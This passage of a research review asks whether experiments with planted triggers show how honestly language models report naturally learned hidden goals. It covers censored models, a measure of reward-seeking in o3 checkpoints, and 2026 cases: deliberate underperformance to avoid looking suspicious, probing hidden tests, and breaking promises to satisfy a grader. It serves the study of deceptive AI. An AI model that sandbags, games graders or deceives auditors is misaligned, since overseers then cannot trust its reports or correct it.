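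Chandna and colleagues repeated one version of the story task with the full stories, a newer model and written reasoning. Training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and the reward no longer rose at the expense of accuracy. In the programming task, they found that about 30% of the problem descriptions had been cut off. They did not repeat the human study or the probe comparison. They accept that training on human feedback can encourage models to mislead people.

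The probe comparison also has a problem that more realistic training might not fix. A sleeper agent writes flawed code when it could have written safe code, so its network may well represent the difference. A model that writes a wrong program because the problem is too hard, or because part of the description is missing, may have no internal sign that the program is wrong. The probe could then fail because there was nothing to detect, rather than because the fault arose naturally. Szablewski and colleagues compared the same behaviour under different kinds of training, so their results are better evidence that planted behaviours are too easy for tools to detect.

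The comparison provides even less evidence about self-reports, because Wen and colleagues did not ask the model about its programs. If it didn't know that they were wrong, an honest answer would not have revealed the errors. Similarly, if the corner-cutting model never noticed that it had left a case unhandled, no question about its habits would reveal this.

### Planted secrets and censored facts

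Censored language models can fail to give correct answers even when they have the relevant knowledge. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) studies models from Chinese developers that often refuse, deflect or give false answers on politically sensitive subjects. The same models sometimes answer correctly, so they have at least some of the knowledge they usually withhold.

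Casademunt and colleagues generated 960 questions on 12 subjects and selected 100 that Qwen3-32B, one of the censored models, answered least accurately. They used ten to tune their methods and the other 90 for testing. To collect correct facts, they asked an uncensored model each question 20 times, kept facts that came up at least three times, and had another model check them. They used the resulting list of more than 1,500 facts to score answers from Qwen3-32B and a smaller censored model with eight billion parameters.

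*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* had already tried some of the same methods on models trained to keep a secret. Some methods that worked on the planted secrets failed on the censored models.

| Method | Planted secrets | Censored models |
|---|---|---|
| Write the start of the model's answer and let it continue | Among the most effective | Revealed more true facts, though the smaller model also made more false claims |
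| Have the model write the user's side of the conversation | Among the most effective | Less honest than ordinary questioning |
| Break the activations down with a sparse autoencoder | Helped an auditor guess the secret, but less than the best methods | No clear evidence that it helped |

Having the model write the user's side of the conversation works only if training for secrecy affects just what the model says as the assistant. On the censored models, this method mostly failed for practical reasons. The smaller model usually stopped after a few words, while the larger one finished the user's message and then wrote a censored answer to it. The two studies also used different underlying models and different kinds of secret, so we can't attribute the difference in results entirely to whether the secrecy was planted. Still, the difference is a reason to be wary of using planted secrets to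 choose between auditing methods.

Three other methods worked best on the censored models. One drops the chat format and has the model continue a document in which an "unbiased" AI corrects a censored one. Another puts 16 questions with truthful answers in the prompt before the real question. The third fine-tunes the model on examples of honesty unrelated to the censored subjects. Across ten responses per question, fine-tuning raised the share of facts the smaller model revealed from 26% to 73%. The first two methods also worked on much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1.

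These methods may work partly by disrupting the censorship rather than by making the model more honest. Filling the prompt with ordinary conversations unrelated to truthfulness helped noticeably, and so did fine-tuning on a standard set of chat examples. If the censorship depends on a familiar kind of conversation, almost any unusual setting might weaken it. A hidden goal that the model pursues in many settings might be harder to disrupt.

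Casademunt and colleagues also asked the models about their own answers, so their study provides the most direct evidence on self-reports in these natural cases. In one test, they showed a model its answer as if another model had written it and asked whether it was accurate. In the other, they asked the model straight after it answered whether it had just said anything inaccurate or biased.

When their answers were presented as another model's, the models judged them well, almost matching an uncensored model. When asked directly about its own answers, the larger model often admitted its false statements, but it also reported errors in truthful answers more often than when judging them as another model's. The smaller model did worse, admitting to errors more often after truthful answers than after untruthful ones.

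So a model can have the relevant knowledge, use it to judge a text, and still give a worthless report about itself. Planted-trigger experiments usually don't show whether the model knows the answer. Even if their results lead us to underestimate what models know about their naturally learned goals, we may not be underestimating what models will say about those goals when asked directly.

However, neither question asked for the condition under which the model censors its answers. The models came closest to stating it when they continued the document about the two AIs. Larger models often listed further questions that the censored AI would not answer truthfully. Those lists could reflect knowledge of the model's own behaviour, but the document had already described the AI as censored and Chinese, and the subjects such systems avoid are widely written about. An uncensored model might produce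 much the same list, and nobody can tell the two explanations apart without making that comparison.

The case is also only partly natural, because the developers may have intended the censorship. If they did, it was hidden only from users. The case concerns facts about the world, so it shows how well questioning recovers knowledge that training has suppressed rather than how well a model reports its own habits.

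### Measuring a goal by changing beliefs

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from the safety organisation Apollo Research and OpenAI, studied reward-seeking, which is closer to a naturally learned goal. A reward-seeking model bases its behaviour on what it believes its grader, the process that scores its work, will reward. If the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeking model behaves the same as one that shares the developers' aims, so watching them in normal conditions can't distinguish them.

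Asking the model doesn't solve the problem, because a capable model may treat the question as another test. In one transcript, a model reasoned that it should favour users over graders because graders would reward that. GPT-5.5 similarly recognised a conflict between a user and a grader as a test and followed the user. Højmark and colleagues picked these transcripts as illustrations, so the transcripts don't show how often models reason this way, but they do show how a reward-seeking model could give exactly the answer its developers hoped for.

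The team therefore changed the model's beliefs instead of asking about its goals. They trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One set said that the grader prefers a certain coding style and the developer's leadership prefers the alternative. The other set said the reverse. Each copy then wrote code without any reminder of the documents, and the researchers measured how often it used each style.

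They first tried documents about only one party's preference, which did not work. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a style, assumed that the leadership would approve of it, and adopted it. Setting two parties against each other removes this ambiguity. With R for how often a copy uses style f, G for the grader and D for the other party, the measure is

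Δ = logit R(G prefers f, D prefers the alternative) − logit R(G prefers the alternative, D prefers f),

where logit R is log[R / (1 − R)]. A positive value means that the model leans towards the grader's side. The logarithm prevents the measure from shrinking just because a style is already very common or very rare.

The researchers applied this to four copies of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that aimed at capability and included no safety training. On average across 14 coding evaluations, later copies sided with the grader more strongly than earlier ones, whether the grader conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or European law. The copies differed much less when the conflict did not involve the grader, so later copies had not simply become more responsive to any party the documents described.

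A second experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. The documents claimed either that the grader rewards finishing the task no matter what while the leadership wants honesty, or the reverse. In the test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and could finish the task only by breaking the promise.

| Copy of o3 | Breaks its promise if it believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Breaks its promise if it believes the grader rewards honesty |
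|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

On the logit scale, the difference is about 0.75 for the early copy and 4.2 for the late one. The late copy already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it read any documents, so the large effect came from making it believe honesty was rewarded. A developer who saw only the resulting good behaviour might think the model had become honest. A second test, in which the model had to falsify a report to avoid bad consequences, gave a similar pattern.

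To check their method, Højmark and colleagues trained models to please a known party and tested whether the method identified that party. It usually did, but a model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader on three of four evaluations. The original model already leaned that way, and the training to please users seems to have worked least well. They also tested two models that the research organisation Redwood Research had trained to cheat on coding tests. For one choice of style, the average shift towards the grader was 86 percentage points in one of these models, compared with 33 in the original. In the other, it was 15 points, compared with 2.

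This works much like the tests psychologists use to tell goals from habits. A fixed habit, such as always using one style of quotation mark, should stay much the same when the model's beliefs about rewards change. This evidence suggests that the late copy of o3 had something more like a goal than the 2024 model did.

But the method doesn't distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that wants it as a means to something else. It compares only the parties that the researchers chose, so another influence might matter more than any of them. The increase during training comes from a single run of one model, and the documents might have changed the models in unintended ways. The researchers say that if the method found no effect in a new model, they couldn't be sure whether the model was free of reward-seeking or the documents had failed to change its beliefs.

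The goal was also partly visible. In tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, the early and late copies wrote about the grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts and acted to satisfy it in 39% to 42%. At least some of those actions came with no written mention of the grader, but anyone who read enough of the reasoning would have noticed the pattern. Writing about the grader during training also gives a model practice at stating its reasons, so results from planted triggers probably underestimate a reward-seeking model's ability to describe what it is doing.

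Tests with implanted triggers are likely to overestimate how honestly a model that has learned to care about graders would report that goal, because the model may treat an auditor's question as another graded task. It may deny caring about graders if it expects a reward for the denial, or admit to goals it doesn't have if it has learned that admissions earn rewards.

Researchers could test this with the same method, by training one copy of the late model on documents claiming that graders reward models for admitting an interest in their scores, and another on documents claiming that graders penalise it. They would then ask both copies whether they base their behaviour on what graders want. If the first copy admitted it and the second denied it, neither answer would be much evidence about the goal.

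### Unintended tendencies in models from 2026

Developers and evaluators have reported related tendencies in several models released or tested in 2026. Højmark and colleagues collect examples from Anthropic's system cards, the documents it publishes about new models, and from METR, an organisation that evaluates models. The evidence comes from the models' written reasoning, their actions and their activations.

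One example of written reasoning closely resembles the corner-cutting model. Anthropic reported that a Claude Mythos model gained access to the correct answers for a task without permission, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". The model wrote down a condition much like "nobody will check" while acting on it, which suggests that a model can put such a condition into words, at least while it is in the situation. The example doesn't show that the model would name the condition later if an auditor asked about its general habits.

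A model's actions can be clear evidence of a behaviour even when the model gives no reason for it. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol put code into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a task's hidden tests. In METR's set-up, the model had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had evaluated. These actions don't establish whether the model seeks high scores in general or has learned particular tricks for tasks with hidden tests.

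Activations can also show that a model is aware of a grader it doesn't mention. In about 5% of the training episodes that Anthropic sampled from Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor found signs of this although neither the prompt nor the model's own text mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, probes showed that the network represented easy-to-cheat tasks differently from hard-to-cheat ones, and the difference grew during training. Suppressing the representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward. But Anthropic described the effects as mostly superficial, such as changes in style and presentation, so they are weak evidence of a harmful goal.

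None of this evidence comes from asking a model about the tendency. A developer looking for cheating has good reason to use transcripts and activations, because they don't depend on the model's cooperation. But these cases would also have been useful tests of self-reports. For example, Anthropic could ask Claude Opus 4.8 when it pays attention to how its work will be graded, then compare the answer with the episodes that Anthropic's monitor flagged. Asking a copy from before reinforcement learning the same question would show how much of the answer was general knowledge about AI training.

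### Whether anyone has found a natural hidden goal

None of these cases is a confirmed example of a naturally learned hidden goal. OLMo 2 has a conditional behaviour that its developers did not intend, but nothing suggests that it complies with harmful requests in pursuit of a goal. The censored models withhold facts, probably because their developers wanted them to. Wen and colleagues' models learned to produce convincing errors under training conditions that may have been unrealistic. The late copy of o3 is the best candidate, since its behaviour followed its beliefs about what would be rewarded. But it often wrote openly about the grader, and the experiment did not establish its ultimate aim.

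This leaves a gap in the argument from planted triggers to natural goals, because the most important input in the example with invented numbers was how often models report natural goals. Measuring that would require a set of models whose natural goals were already known, and researchers don't yet have even one clear case.

The cases that researchers find may also be unrepresentative. If a model readily told its developers about an unwanted goal during training, they would probably correct it early, and nobody would study it as a hidden goal. The remaining goals would be the ones that models report least often, so studying them would make self-reports look worse than they are. But researchers can study only the goals that some method has revealed. If those also tend to be the goals that models can most easily put into words, as with the copies of o3 that wrote about their graders, self-reports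 would look better than they are for undiscovered goals.
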